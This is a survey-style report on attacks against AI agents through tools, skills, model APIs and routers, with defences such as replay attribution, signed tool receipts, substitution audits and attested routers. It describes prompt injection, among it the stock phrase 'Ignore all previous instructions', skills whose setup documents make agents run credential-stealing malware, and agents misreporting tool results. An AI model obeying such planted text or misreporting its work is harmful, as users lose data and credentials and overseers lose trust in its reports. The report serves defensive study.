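Replay gives stronger evidence. An investigator could proceed as follows:

1. Restore the context exactly as it was before the model produced the email call.
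2. Run the model 20 times and count how often it produces the call again.
3. Replace one item, such as the weather result, with a harmless version, or remove it, and run the model another 20 times.
4. Subtract the second rate from the first. The difference estimates how much that item contributed.

If the call appears in 16 of the first 20 runs and in none of the second 20, the weather result was almost certainly a cause. Andres Freund made a similar comparison with XZ Utils when he timed logins with and without the new library. *CausalArmor* (2026) removes one piece of text at a time to decide when an agent needs protection. In a case study in *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), an assistant had followed an emailed instruction to send a user's address data to an outsider. The method traced the action to one tool result and then to the injected sentence within it. But that sentence began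 with "Ignore all previous instructions", and a subtler one might be harder to isolate.

Testing 40 items by removing one at a time, with 20 runs each, takes 800 runs of the model on a long context. Testing every pair takes 15,600. Pairs matter because removing single items can give misleading results. If two tool results contain the same malicious instruction, removing either one changes nothing, so neither appears to cause the harm. Single removals also mislead when the harm requires two items together, because removing either one prevents it and makes that item appear fully responsible.

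Shah uses Shapley values to handle shared responsibility. This method from game theory averages each step's contribution over many combinations of the others. In an artificial case where two steps both had to go wrong, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45 and gave a third, irrelevant step almost nothing. The correct total was 0.91. Shah tested accuracy only on artificial cases, where the cause was known in advance.

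Shah's own procedure makes the model decide again at each step, without changing the text. The agent became committed to its mistake at the last step where a new decision still changes the outcome. This narrows the search to the text the model had at that point, but the investigator must still work out which part of it mattered.

Replay has practical limits too. The provider may have withdrawn the version of the model that made the mistake. An investigator can't send a payment again, and must use recorded or simulated results instead. Once the replayed agent takes a different path, there is no record of what the real tools would have returned. *CausalFlow* (2026) reruns a step when it has a program that can do so, such as a Python interpreter, and otherwise uses a predicted result. Engineers debugging an ordinary program that depends on a remote web API have some of these problems, but the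 rest of their program follows the same rules every time.

Causing an action is also different from being at fault for it. An honest weather report causes the agent to suggest a jacket, and replay would show that. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to tell the two apart by weakening anything in the outside text that might direct the agent while keeping the information. Their system reruns the agent on this version before each tool call and blocks the call if the agent no longer makes it. It stopped every attack in a fixed set and used about twice as many tokens as usual. Attackers who knew how the defence worked and could adapt to it succeeded 6.6% of the time against an agent using Gemini 2.5. The paper excludes cases in which the user has told the agent to do whatever a file says, because the outside text is then supposed to determine the action.

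### Asking the agent

Asking the agent why it sent the email, or reading the reasoning it wrote at the time, would take much less work, but He et al. argue that a compromised agent's explanation is unsafe evidence. The model can produce a plausible justification afterwards, and the attacker's text can influence that justification too. They don't measure how often this happens.

Reasoning written before the action may be more useful, since the models that silently passed on false results had often noted their doubts in it. But a model can be influenced by a sentence that it never mentions. An investigator can treat a remark such as "the weather service requires this report" as a lead, then rerun the model without the weather result to see whether it still makes the email call.

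### Are MCP calls easier to observe than skills?

The security company Noma argues that skills are harder to monitor than MCP servers, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*. Noma says defenders can see the parameters sent in an MCP call and the response that comes back. They can also see a skill load, but its instructions then take effect inside the model, where defenders can't observe them. If the agent later deletes a file, linking the deletion to a particular instruction "comes down to guesswork". Noma concludes that most organisations have governed only the observable half of their agents' extensions. It sells products for securing agents, so it benefits if companies believe they have this gap.

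The claim is right about calls, since a log of structured requests and responses makes it easy to find every email an agent has sent, while a skill that only changes how the agent thinks leaves no comparable entry. But the influence of an MCP server's text on the agent's next decision is just as hidden as a skill's, and the log may not contain any calls to that server, as with Invariant Labs' adding tool.

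Skills also have an advantage that Noma's distinction leaves out. An investigator can read all of a skill's files and remove them for a replay, while the code of a remote MCP server stays with its provider. When a skill leads an agent to delete a file or send an email, the agent does so through a tool, and the host program can log the tool's calls. So for both kinds of extension, an organisation can observe the agent's actions much better than their causes.

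Noma itself credits skills with resisting rug pulls better, because some MCP servers fetch their newest version each time an agent loads them.

### Whose name is on the action?

The email service may record the wrong sender in its own log. An agent usually acts with a credential the user has given it, such as an access token. If the token is valid, the service records that the user sent the email. The entry looks the same whether the user typed the message, asked the agent to write it or knew nothing about it.

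The problem grows when an MCP server passes the credential it receives on to another service, a weakness that Kraishan estimated in about one server in 200. The last service in the chain then records the user's name, although the user, the agent or a server in between might have started the action. Hardy's confused deputy problem therefore also affects investigators, who can't tell from that record who started the action.

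Companies often give an agent a shared service account. According to Help Net Security, Noma objects that the account has broad access that never expires, and every successful attack gains all of it. Investigators also can't tell from the log which user's request the agent was handling. Noma recommends credentials that belong to one user, cover one task and expire.

Misleading log entries predate language models, since a script that runs with an employee's password leaves them too. But an investigator can read the script to find out what it was going to do. With an agent, the investigator has to match the service's log with the host program's record of the context, and many services have no field for noting that an agent was involved. A token that names both the user and the agent would show who acted, but not whose text the agent was following.

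### Signed tool receipts

An agent can also misreport what its tools did. It may say it checked the weather when it made no tool call, or that a search found five emails when it found three. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, March 2026) proposes a remedy.

In Basu's system, the host program writes a receipt for each tool call it carries out. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, the number of results, hashes of the input and output, and a few extracted facts, such as an email's sender. The host signs it with an HMAC, a kind of hash that only somebody with a secret key can compute. The model doesn't have the key, so it can't forge a receipt for a call that never took place.

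The model then labels each claim in its answer by its source and cites a receipt. If it writes "Alice sent you five emails" and the receipt records three, the host can warn the user. "Alice seems worried" gets a different label because it is an inference from the emails. Claude models supplied the labels about 92% of the time, GPT-4 88% and open models 85%. Even without labels, the host can catch a wrong count or an invented receipt.

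Basu tested the system on 1,800 scenarios in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a deliberately inserted error. The system caught 94.2% of references to calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. The check took less than 15 milliseconds per answer. Inserted errors may be easier to catch than those a model makes by itself, since each changed a known detail in an otherwise correct answer.

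Basu states that altering the number of results would invalidate a receipt's signature, but the published signature formula leaves out that number and the extracted facts. A checker would have to work out both again from the saved output, whose hash the signature does cover.

A valid receipt gives an investigator good evidence that the host program made a particular call and received a particular answer. It doesn't show that the answer was true or that it caused the agent's next action. The provider has signed nothing, so it can deny having sent the text. An HMAC is also weak evidence in a dispute between companies, because anyone with the key to check a receipt could have created it. If the provider signed each answer with its own private key, outsiders could verify who sent it, as they can with a signed software package.

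## What if the outside service is itself a model, or carries the model's answers?

Most developers who build agents do not run the language model themselves. Their host program sends the context to another company's web API, so the model is a third-party service too.

A model provider can advertise one model and serve a cheaper one. A router, which forwards requests and answers between agents and model providers, can change an answer before the agent acts on it. Neither risk has a close parallel in a weather tool. Both also apply to sub-agents that someone else hosts, which can also mislead the main agent with false summaries.

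### A fresh answer has no known hash

Ordinary software has middlemen too. A mirror is a server that distributes copies of other people's packages, and its operator could tamper with them. But a hash published by the author exposes any change, because the file existed before the download and is the same for everyone.

A model's answer does not exist until somebody asks the question, so nobody can publish its hash in advance. A user who has a copy of the model could try to recreate the answer. Cai, Shi and colleagues tried this with two small models in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), always taking the most likely token to remove randomness. Over 100 prompts, the answers from commercial APIs never exactly matched their own, probably because of differences in hardware and software. An auditor trying to identify the model therefore has to compare many answers statistically.

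### Advertised and actual distributions

Cai and colleagues define the audit in terms of probabilities. For a prompt *x*, the advertised model produces each possible answer *y* with probability P_spec(*y*|*x*), and the service the customer actually reaches produces it with probability P_actual(*y*|*x*). The provider is honest if

P_actual(*y*|*x*) = P_spec(*y*|*x*)

for every prompt that customers send. If the two differ for some prompt, the provider has substituted something.

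A careful cheat would substitute only some of the answers. If the provider sends a share *p* of requests to the advertised model and the rest to a cheaper one, with distribution P_alt, customers receive a mixture:

P_actual = *p* × P_spec + (1 − *p*) × P_alt

Subtracting P_spec from both sides gives

P_actual − P_spec = (1 − *p*) × (P_alt − P_spec)

If a provider answers one request in ten with a different model, the difference the auditor is looking for shrinks to a tenth of the difference between the two models. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues used a compressed version of the advertised model as the substitute. When it supplied 20% of the answers, a standard statistical test flagged the mixture only about 5% of the time, as often as it would flag an honest service.

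A provider can also cheat on an audit by recognising questions from well-known benchmarks and sending them to the genuine model. Asking the model for its name is also unreliable, because other companies' models usually claimed to be Meta's Llama when a hidden instruction told them to.

### Honest services that look dishonest

Few honest providers would pass the strict definition. A provider chooses the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. It may also penalise repeated words, add a default system message or store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. These choices all change the distribution of answers, and providers seldom document them.

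Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *API-TAIL* with Qwen3.8-27B, whose developer's official service applies a penalty to discourage repetition. When their audit did not account for penalties, it flagged the developer's own service for substitution in up to 26.9% of trials.

They therefore count a service as honest if the advertised model could have produced its answers under any of 16 to 19 common configurations. This list does not cover every configuration. One provider openly adds its own system message, and the audit flagged it in 79% of trials with short answers and 99% with long ones. That provider may well be serving the right model, but its answers also depend on a system message that its customers did not write.

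### How API-TAIL works

API-TAIL, published in October 2026, uses only the text that a service returns. The auditor also needs a copy of the advertised model, which rules out closed models such as GPT and Claude. A typical audit sends 200 prompts, one answer each, and then goes as follows:

1. The auditor's copy of the model reads each answer and computes the surprisal of every token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Unlikely tokens have high surprisal.
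2. The auditor adds up how far each token's surprisal *s* exceeds the expected value *H* at that point, and divides by the standard deviation of the total, computed from the variance *σ*² at each token: *z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) ÷ √(Σ*σ*²). Answers that the model wrote itself should mostly score near zero.
3. The auditor chooses the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch come closest to adding up to zero.
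4. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3, and flags the service if there are too many. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, "too many" means more than 7 out of 200.

Step 3 distinguishes honest differences in settings from a substituted model. A different temperature or penalty makes all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, and adjusting the temperature removes most of that shift, but a substitute model produces individual answers that look odd at any temperature. To set the limit in step 4, the auditor simulates honest audits under every configuration on the list, finds the 95th percentile of the count for each, and uses the highest.

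Mei and colleagues required a false-alarm rate of at most 10% for every honest service, not just on average. The highest rate among the 26 ordinary services they tested was 6.9%. The table shows the method's power, meaning the share of audits that catch a provider who substitutes 5%, 10% or 25% of answers. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Answers | 5% | 10% | 25% |
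|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous version, hosted by another company | Short | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| | | Long | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| | Previous version, hosted by its developer | Short | 11% | 42% | 78% |
| | | Long | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| | | Long | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Cheaper model from the same family | Short | 29% | 89% | 100% |
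| | | Long | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Unrelated models are easy to catch, but closely related ones are harder. Doubling the number of requests usually helps, for example raising the 33% in the first row to 62%. But it didn't help detect the previous version of Qwen on its developer's platform, which the audit nearly always missed when answers were long. The same version from another company was much easier to detect. A clean audit therefore doesn't rule out substitution by a well-matched model.

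An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor, so a customer could repeat it often. The prompts came from ordinary conversations, code and mathematics, which should be harder for a provider to recognise than benchmark questions. However, the researchers made the mixtures from real answers, and no provider was trying to evade the test.

### Secret marks in reasoning summaries

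A customer can run API-TAIL without the provider's knowledge. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, SUMMARK, that needs the provider's cooperation. It uses the short summaries of a model's hidden reasoning that some services show beside the answer.

Before the audit, a trusted auditor gives each model its own secret list of about 30% of the tokens in its vocabulary. The auditor also trains a small add-on that makes the model use the listed tokens more often in its summaries. During the audit, the auditor counts those tokens in a summary from the service and compares the result with the normal count for the advertised model. A summary from a different model should contain fewer of them.

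With a false-alarm rate of 1%, SUMMARK detected on average between 97.5% and 100% of substitutions, depending on the subject, and 87.4% for the hardest pair of models. It needs only one summary, whereas API-TAIL needs a batch of answers. The auditor also doesn't have to run the model during the check. But the main tests used models with only 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Rewriting the summaries with the help of a second language lowered average detection on mathematics from 99.9% to 79.0%, and a substitute model trained to imitate marked summaries passed as genuine up to 62.9% of the time.

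The larger gap is that SUMMARK checks the summary but not the answer, so a provider could produce the summary with the advertised model and the answer with a cheaper one. The method suits a contract or a regulator's inspection, where the provider has agreed to take part and someone can also ask how the summary and the answer are connected.

### Twenty routers that sell GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5

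A router is another party that could switch the model. It holds accounts with several providers and gives its customers one address and one key for all of them. People use routers because they are convenient or cheaper, or because they sell models that are not available in their region.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 routers that sell access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Since these models are closed, the researchers used the official APIs as their reference. They asked knowledge questions that the genuine models answer correctly and cheaper models tend to miss.

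The answers differed noticeably from the official ones at seven of the ten routers that charged less than the official price, and at two of the ten that did not. With such small groups, that contrast could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The researchers retested 35 combinations of router and model 11 to 18 days later, and the result changed for seven of them. Changed instructions or stored answers could also cause a noticeable difference, so a difference does not prove that the router used another model.

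Billing was another concern, because five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. A router might have added thousands of tokens of hidden instructions, or it might have inflated the count, and the customer can't tell which. Wu and colleagues could track their account balance at one of these routers, and they confirmed that they had paid for the extra tokens.

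### What a router can do to an answer

The connections from the agent to the router and from the router to the provider are both encrypted, but the router decrypts the traffic between them. It can therefore read the whole conversation in plain text, including any passwords, and edit what it forwards. If the model calls a tool to get the weather in Paris, the router can replace that call with a command to download and run a script. The host program receives a well-formed tool call and can't detect that it didn't come from the model.

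Indirect prompt injection works only if the model follows the injected instructions. A malicious router acts after the model has produced its answer, so training models to resist injected instructions doesn't protect against it.

In April 2026, Liu, Shou and colleagues (*Your Agent Is Mine*, 2026) bought access to 28 such routers from Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

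- One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into answers.
- Two routers used triggers to evade detection, so that an ordinary test might see only honest answers.
- Seventeen routers accessed Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait.
- One router took cryptocurrency using a private key that belonged to the researchers.

An honest operator with poor security can also put its customers at risk. Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected decoy routers, which handled about 2 billion tokens of other people's traffic. That traffic exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran without asking anyone to approve its actions.

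Wu and colleagues found no confirmed injection in the 3,332 answers they screened, but this doesn't contradict the earlier result. If nine routers in 428 inject code, a random sample of 20 would contain none of them about 65% of the time:

(1 − 9/428)²⁰ ≈ 0.65

Their routers also came from a different part of the market, since all accepted credit cards or PayPal and had an English interface. Their test requests were harmless and self-contained, so they could not trigger an attack that waits for credentials or a longer session. Neither sample was random, so the true share of malicious routers is unknown.

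### Effects on coding agents

In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (July 2026), Fu, Li and colleagues examined what happens in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode after a router has altered an answer. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls and inserted each one into three real programming tasks, for 1,200 runs per configuration. In the crudest version, the router replaced the whole answer with the malicious call, while in the subtlest it had the model generate a new answer in which the call seemed to belong.

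No agent blocked any of the malicious calls. That was expected in modes that approve every action, but the more cautious modes failed too. Claude Code's planning mode is meant to be read-only, but it enforced this through an instruction to the model, which the router's call bypassed. Some agents send risky actions to a model for review, but those requests went through the same router.

Users might not notice the attack from the results. In the comparison of four models behind Claude Code, the share of tasks completed fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points.

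Two added safeguards helped somewhat. A list of permitted websites and packages stopped 31% to 44% of malicious calls. A reviewing model that the agent contacted without going through the router stopped 39% to 64%, depending on the model and the type of attack. Both safeguards also blocked legitimate actions, which made up about half of everything one reviewer blocked. Fu and colleagues used only three tasks and ran each combination once, so the exact rates may not carry over to other work.

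A router can also make a change that wouldn't look suspicious to a reviewer. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug fix for Django, a framework for building websites. The model's fix called a function that makes text from users safe to display. The router replaced that function with `mark_safe`, which tells Django to skip the protection. Claude Code applied the edit, which passed all the tests, and reported a verified fix. In a larger experiment with 500 pairs of programming problems and solutions (100 for each of five models), 99.7% of the tampered solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakened code.

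### Provider-signed answers

One remedy is for the provider to sign each answer as the model produces it. Email servers have long used a similar scheme, called DKIM, to show that nobody has altered a message on its way through other servers. Luo and colleagues built a version for tool calls:

1. The provider's software extracts the tool calls from the answer, along with the field that records why the model stopped. It puts them into a standard form, so that harmless reformatting by a router makes no difference.
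2. It computes a hash of this and a hash of the user's request, adds the session and turn numbers, and signs the result with the provider's private key.
3. The router forwards the answer and the signature.
4. A small program beside the agent computes the hashes again from what it received and checks the signature with the provider's public key. If anything doesn't match, the agent never sees the call.

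The request and the turn number prevent a router from reusing a genuine call from another conversation. A router could also delete the signature, so the checking program has to know beforehand that this provider always signs. It must get that information, and the public key, through a channel the router doesn't control.

A valid signature proves that the provider issued these tool calls in reply to this request. In the tests, the system rejected every altered call and none of 694 unaltered answers, although that result is also consistent with wrongly rejecting up to 0.4% of unaltered answers. The signature doesn't cover prose, so a router could still change 25°C to 35°C in a written weather report. It also doesn't show which model the provider used, since a provider that secretly serves a cheaper model can sign that model's calls too.

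Providers would have to adopt such a scheme. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports that Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signed its answers.

### Attested routers

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, protect the answer without any help from the provider. Their router, AEGIS, handles messages inside an enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read or change. The hardware can also attest to what is running there, which means that it signs a statement containing a hash of the program. Using the router involves these steps:

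1. The operator publishes the source code of the part that handles messages and records its hash in a public log. The code is only 851 lines long.
2. The user, or somebody the user trusts, reads the code, builds the program from it and confirms that the hash is the same.
3. At the start of each session, the user's software sends the enclave a fresh random number. The hardware returns a signed statement with the program's hash, that number and the enclave's encryption certificate.
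4. The user's software checks all three and only then sends the request, encrypted so that only the enclave can read it.
5. The enclave passes the request to a provider on a fixed list and returns the answer unchanged. The operator learns the number of tokens, for billing, but not the text.

With attestation, there is again a fixed file to check. The answers are new each time, but the program that carries them stays the same, so a hash can identify it. Attestation proves "code identity, not benignity", as the researchers put it, so somebody still has to read the code. To test whether coding agents could do this, the researchers planted ten flaws in the code. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight.

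| | Provider-signed tool calls | Attested router |
|---|---|---|
| Router alters a tool call | The user's software rejects it | The operator has no access to it |
| Router alters prose | The signature does not cover it | The operator has no access to it |
| Router reads the conversation | Possible without an optional layer of encryption | The operator sees only sizes, timing and account details |
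| Who has to adopt it | The provider and the user | The router's operator and the user |
| Typical added time | 3.0 ms per answer, including encryption | 5.7 ms per small request, plus 12 ms per session |

Both delays are tiny compared with the seconds a model often takes to answer. An ordinary router running the same code took 3.7 ms, so the enclave accounted for only 2.0 ms. Large messages take longer, with a delay of 183 ms for a 4 MB request.

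AEGIS depends on the hardware being sound, and researchers have broken other enclaves by observing side effects such as memory access. Sizes and timing can also leak information. Xie and colleagues note that an observer can work out the length of each token in a streamed answer and use those lengths to reconstruct some of the text.

Providers could use the same kind of hardware to prove which model they are running, because a model's parameters are also a fixed file with a hash. When Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model this way with 64 simultaneous requests, it produced 2.9% fewer tokens per second, and the first token arrived after 79 ms instead of 68. Users could then confirm which model is running instead of estimating it with API-TAIL, but only if the provider offers this proof.

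None of these proofs concerns the content of an answer. If a weather tool's hidden instruction leads the genuine model to issue a call that forwards a user's email, the provider's signature on that call is still valid, an attested router delivers it unchanged, and the agent sends the email.

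## How far do real attacks differ from ordinary supply-chain attacks?

Researchers staged most of the attacks described so far. Criminals have also attacked the tools that agents use, and their methods are a better guide to the danger in practice. We can judge how new an attack is by asking whether it would still have worked without the model, if an ordinary program had used the same package or a person had read the same instructions.

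Supply-chain attacks that need no language model are common. The software company Sonatype counted more than 450,000 new malicious open-source packages in 2025, most of them on npm, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source malware zeroes in on developer environments* (2026). Attackers publish these packages in large batches under names that look familiar. The harmful code usually runs as soon as a developer installs the package, often on a machine that holds passwords and access keys.

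### postmark-mcp

Postmark sends email for other companies' software. It kept an MCP server on GitHub that let agents send email through Postmark, but says it had not published that server on npm. In September 2025 a developer using the name phanpak put a copy on npm as `postmark-mcp`. Version 1.0.16 of the copy had one extra line, which blind-copied every outgoing email to the developer's address. The security company Koi, which discovered the line, called the package the first malicious MCP server seen in real use.

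The attack would have worked without a model. An online shop that sent its receipts through the package would have leaked them in the same way. Because the server added the extra recipient after it received the agent's call, a user who read every call before approving it would have seen nothing wrong, and a model that resisted every injected instruction would not have reduced the leak.

Koi argues that MCP servers are still unlike regular packages, because an agent may use a server hundreds of times without anyone checking. Automatic use increases the number of emails an attacker can steal, but the shop's receipts would also go out unchecked.

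Accounts of the attack's scale and timing conflict. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and presented the package as an example of a tool that is legitimate for months before becoming malicious. According to The Hacker News, the developer uploaded it on 15 September, released version 1.0.16 on 17 September, and had 1,643 downloads in total. In *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025), dated 26 September, Snyk also tells users to assume exposure only from mid-September. The 1,500 downloads can therefore be one week's total but not a steady weekly rate. If these dates are right, the 15 clean versions that supposedly earned developers' trust all came out within about two days.

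Koi also estimated that 300 organisations were leaking between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that 20% of the weekly downloads were in active use, that each belonged to a separate organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi called this guesswork. Only the download figure was measured, and it includes clean versions and probably repeat downloads by automated systems. Nobody has published a count of stolen emails. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but copies already installed kept leaking emails.

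### Fake prerequisites on ClawHub

At the start of February 2026, Koi (2026) published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and reported 341 as malicious. Of these, 335 belonged to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. Publishing a skill required only a GitHub account at least a week old.

A ClawHavoc skill offered something useful, such as summaries of YouTube videos, but its instructions began with a "Prerequisites" section that required installing a program named openclaw-agent. On Windows, the program came in a password-locked archive, which stops antivirus scanners from inspecting the contents. On a Mac, the reader had to paste a script into the terminal. The script downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month.

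These instructions could deceive a person or an agent, and Koi does not report how often each followed them. Without a model, this would have been an ordinary fake-installer attack. Three of the remaining six skills used a similar fake installer. The other three carried the harmful code themselves, so they depended even less on a reader's judgement. One, `rankaj`, posed as a weather tool and contained a script that sent the agent's credentials file to an outside address. The other two contained hundreds of lines of working code that hid a command giving the attacker access to the machine.

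Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, examined 703 malicious skills that attackers had published on ClawHub. Of these, 607 (86.3%) included a fake prerequisite, and two accounts had together published 569 (81%). One skill, presented as a calculator, contained code to give an attacker remote control, and this code was nearly identical to code in an older malicious package on PyPI. They concluded that most of the sample was familiar supply-chain abuse in a new setting.

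Twelve of the 703 skills (1.7%) instead tried to change the agent's goals, its identity or the priority it gave to instructions. Guo and colleagues know of no counterpart in malicious packages. They also describe a skill named `project-init`, which added an entry to Claude Code's settings so that every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. That example seems less new than they suggest, since malware has long added itself to files that other programs read when they start.

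The sample probably exaggerates how much one campaign dominated. Guo and colleagues started with publicly reported skills and then looked for others by the same accounts, which favours attackers who were already known.

Counts of malicious skills vary widely. The table compares Koi's two counts with a later scan of ClawHub in *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), a scan of seven registries in *MalSkills* (2026), and an earlier survey that *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites.

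| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, ClawHub, early February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | More than 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits*, ClawHub, 20 April 2026 | 66,157 | 627 | 0.95% |
| *MalSkills*, seven registries | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% |
| Survey cited in *SKILLLITE*, several registries | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |

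The malicious share of ClawHub's skills fell mainly because the registry grew quickly, although the scans also used different methods. *SKILLLITE* repeats a claim that more than 800 malicious skills made up roughly 20% of ClawHub, which would be right only if the registry had about 4,000 skills at the time. Antiy CERT, a Chinese security group, had already counted 1,184 malicious skills by 5 February. Li and colleagues report that these came from only 12 accounts, one of which had published 677.

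A few attackers can therefore produce many skills, and these figures include copies. *Technical Report* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills, counted a skill again if someone had republished it under a new name. Registries can also remove skills in bulk. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 skills confirmed in April were still identifiable on ClawHub.

### The Paperclip skills on skills.sh

The campaign on Vercel's registry, skills.sh, relied more on written instructions. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces it to a GitHub account named karli-paperclip. On 2 July 2026 the account's owner copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and its bundled skills. The copied skills were on skills.sh by 5 July and were still harmless at that point.

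On 11 July the attacker added the same setup document in seven places. It described the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and warned agents against using the genuine package. It also included a command for agents to run that downloaded a program, ran it and deleted it. The program searched more than 100 places for passwords and keys and sent any it found to the attacker.

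The main skill files still described legitimate tasks, with instructions to open the setup document only if the agent needed to install or start Paperclip. A reviewer who read only the main files would therefore have missed the command. Agents commonly load documents in stages like this to save context space.

A person who followed the setup document would also have run the malware, but an agent could do so in the middle of another task, without its user ever reading the document. The campaign also used methods that would have worked without a model. The attacker had put malicious code in the copied program, where it ran during normal use, and later added a script that ran on installation. Two packages on PyPI carried similar code.

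Outside researchers spotted the first PyPI package in under two hours and the second within an hour. The skills stayed up for 22 days after they turned malicious and appeared repeatedly on the site's list of trending skills. The command in the setup document was plainly visible, so the delay probably reflects how few people were checking skills at the time more than any difficulty in recognising malicious written instructions.

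The Paperclip skills had more than 1.7 million installs by 2 August, a number that TechRadar put in a headline saying malicious skills were "hitting more victims than ever". The number of victims must be much lower, even apart from repeat installations:

- The total adds up several skills, some with nearly 300,000 installs each. If users usually installed all of them together, 1.7 million would represent roughly 300,000 installations of the set.
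- Some people installed the skills before 11 July, although an agent that later fetched the new files would have been exposed too.
- The written attack did nothing until an agent opened the setup document and ran the command.

Li and colleagues report that the ClawHavoc attackers inflated their skills' download counts and ratings to appear above genuine skills. Zenity Labs ran the Paperclip skills in a test environment and saw them steal credentials.

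### OX Security's study of 542,207 components

In November 2026 OX Security published *Plug and Pray*, a broader study of 542,207 components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and skills that it had analysed between July and October. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OX found that attacks through instructions had overtaken malicious code in some of these ecosystems. OX sells security products and has an interest in showing that existing checks are inadequate.

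None of the main percentages is a share of the 542,207 components.

| Finding | Figure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | Flagged MCP servers |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | Flagged MCP servers |
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 26% | Flagged skills |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 0% | Flagged skills |
| Instructions to send data out | 44% | Apparently flagged skills |
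| OX could find the owner of the source | 70% | MCP servers, against 93% for npm packages |
| Runs on infrastructure the publisher controls | 67% | MCP servers, but unclear whether all or only flagged ones |
| Malicious in the first version OX observed | 82% | Unclear, but presumably servers that OX judged malicious |

Infosecurity Magazine does not give the number of flagged servers or skills, so these figures cannot show how common any of the attacks is. If OX flagged 30 of every 10,000 MCP servers, for example, 22% of those would be six or seven servers, or about 0.07% of the total. That would be consistent with the census of source code that found no overt tool poisoning in the official registry, because the census result is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.09%.

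If OX flagged 1% of servers, the poisoned share would be 0.22%, and something else would have to explain the difference between the two studies' results. The census didn't run any servers, so it could have missed descriptions that don't appear in public code. OX may also have used a broader definition of injection.

Scanners differ widely in how much they flag. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, cites a July study in which existing scanners rated 96.89% of MCP servers as risky. That study's researchers considered the ratings unreliable, and Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. Even selective scanners make mistakes. Manual review confirmed 400 of the 620 skills that *MalSkills* flagged, and 627 of the 2,473 flagged in *From Instructions to Exploits*.

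The 0% for skills mostly reflects their format and isn't evidence that attackers have given up malicious code. A skill is a folder of files, so installing one normally runs no code, but its instructions can still lead an agent to download malware.

Checking for rug pulls by comparing each new version with the one a user approved could help only with tools that start out clean. Given the 82% figure, that would be at most 18% of these servers. However, the first version OX observed may not be the first one the publisher released. If a server turned malicious in June and OX first looked at it in July, it would count towards the 82%, even though users who had approved it in May would have seen it change.

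If the 67% applies to all MCP servers, it reflects a familiar limitation of web APIs. Some of these servers may be run very informally. An earlier OX study of 15,465 public servers, described in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), found hosts that sent their traffic through consumer tunnels, which can make a program on a personal computer reachable from the internet.

### Old attacks in a new setting, or a new class?

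People who see these as old attacks can cite nearly every confirmed case. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026) notes that MCP servers and skills come from the same kinds of registry as other packages, so stolen maintainer accounts and malicious uploads threaten them directly. The security company Straiker says marketplaces for agents inherit the risks of npm and PyPI, with "one new wrinkle": the agent now holds the credentials.

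OX draws the opposite conclusion from its figures. Its research lead, Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, argues that an agent already has the permissions an attacker needs, so the attacker only has to persuade it to use them. This would make malicious code unnecessary. Koc and colleagues make the related point that an agent is expected to trust and follow skills, so a document can lead straight to an action.

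Part of this disagreement is about labels. OX found injection or poisoning in 26% of flagged skills, while Guo and colleagues found attacks on the agent itself in only 1.7% of malicious ones. A fake prerequisite can count as prompt injection because it is a written instruction that an agent may follow, and Guo and colleagues use one as an example of prompt injection. But in their count of real skills, they classify it as malware delivery because of what it installs, so the same ClawHavoc skill could support either side of the disagreement.

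An attack can enter through an ordinary software supply chain but depend on a language model to do harm. Help Net Security describes a case in which someone tampered with Amazon Q, an assistant for programmers, through a GitHub pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. This was an ordinary way in, but the change was an instruction to the assistant to wipe the user's files and cloud resources, which would have been harmless text without a model to act on it.

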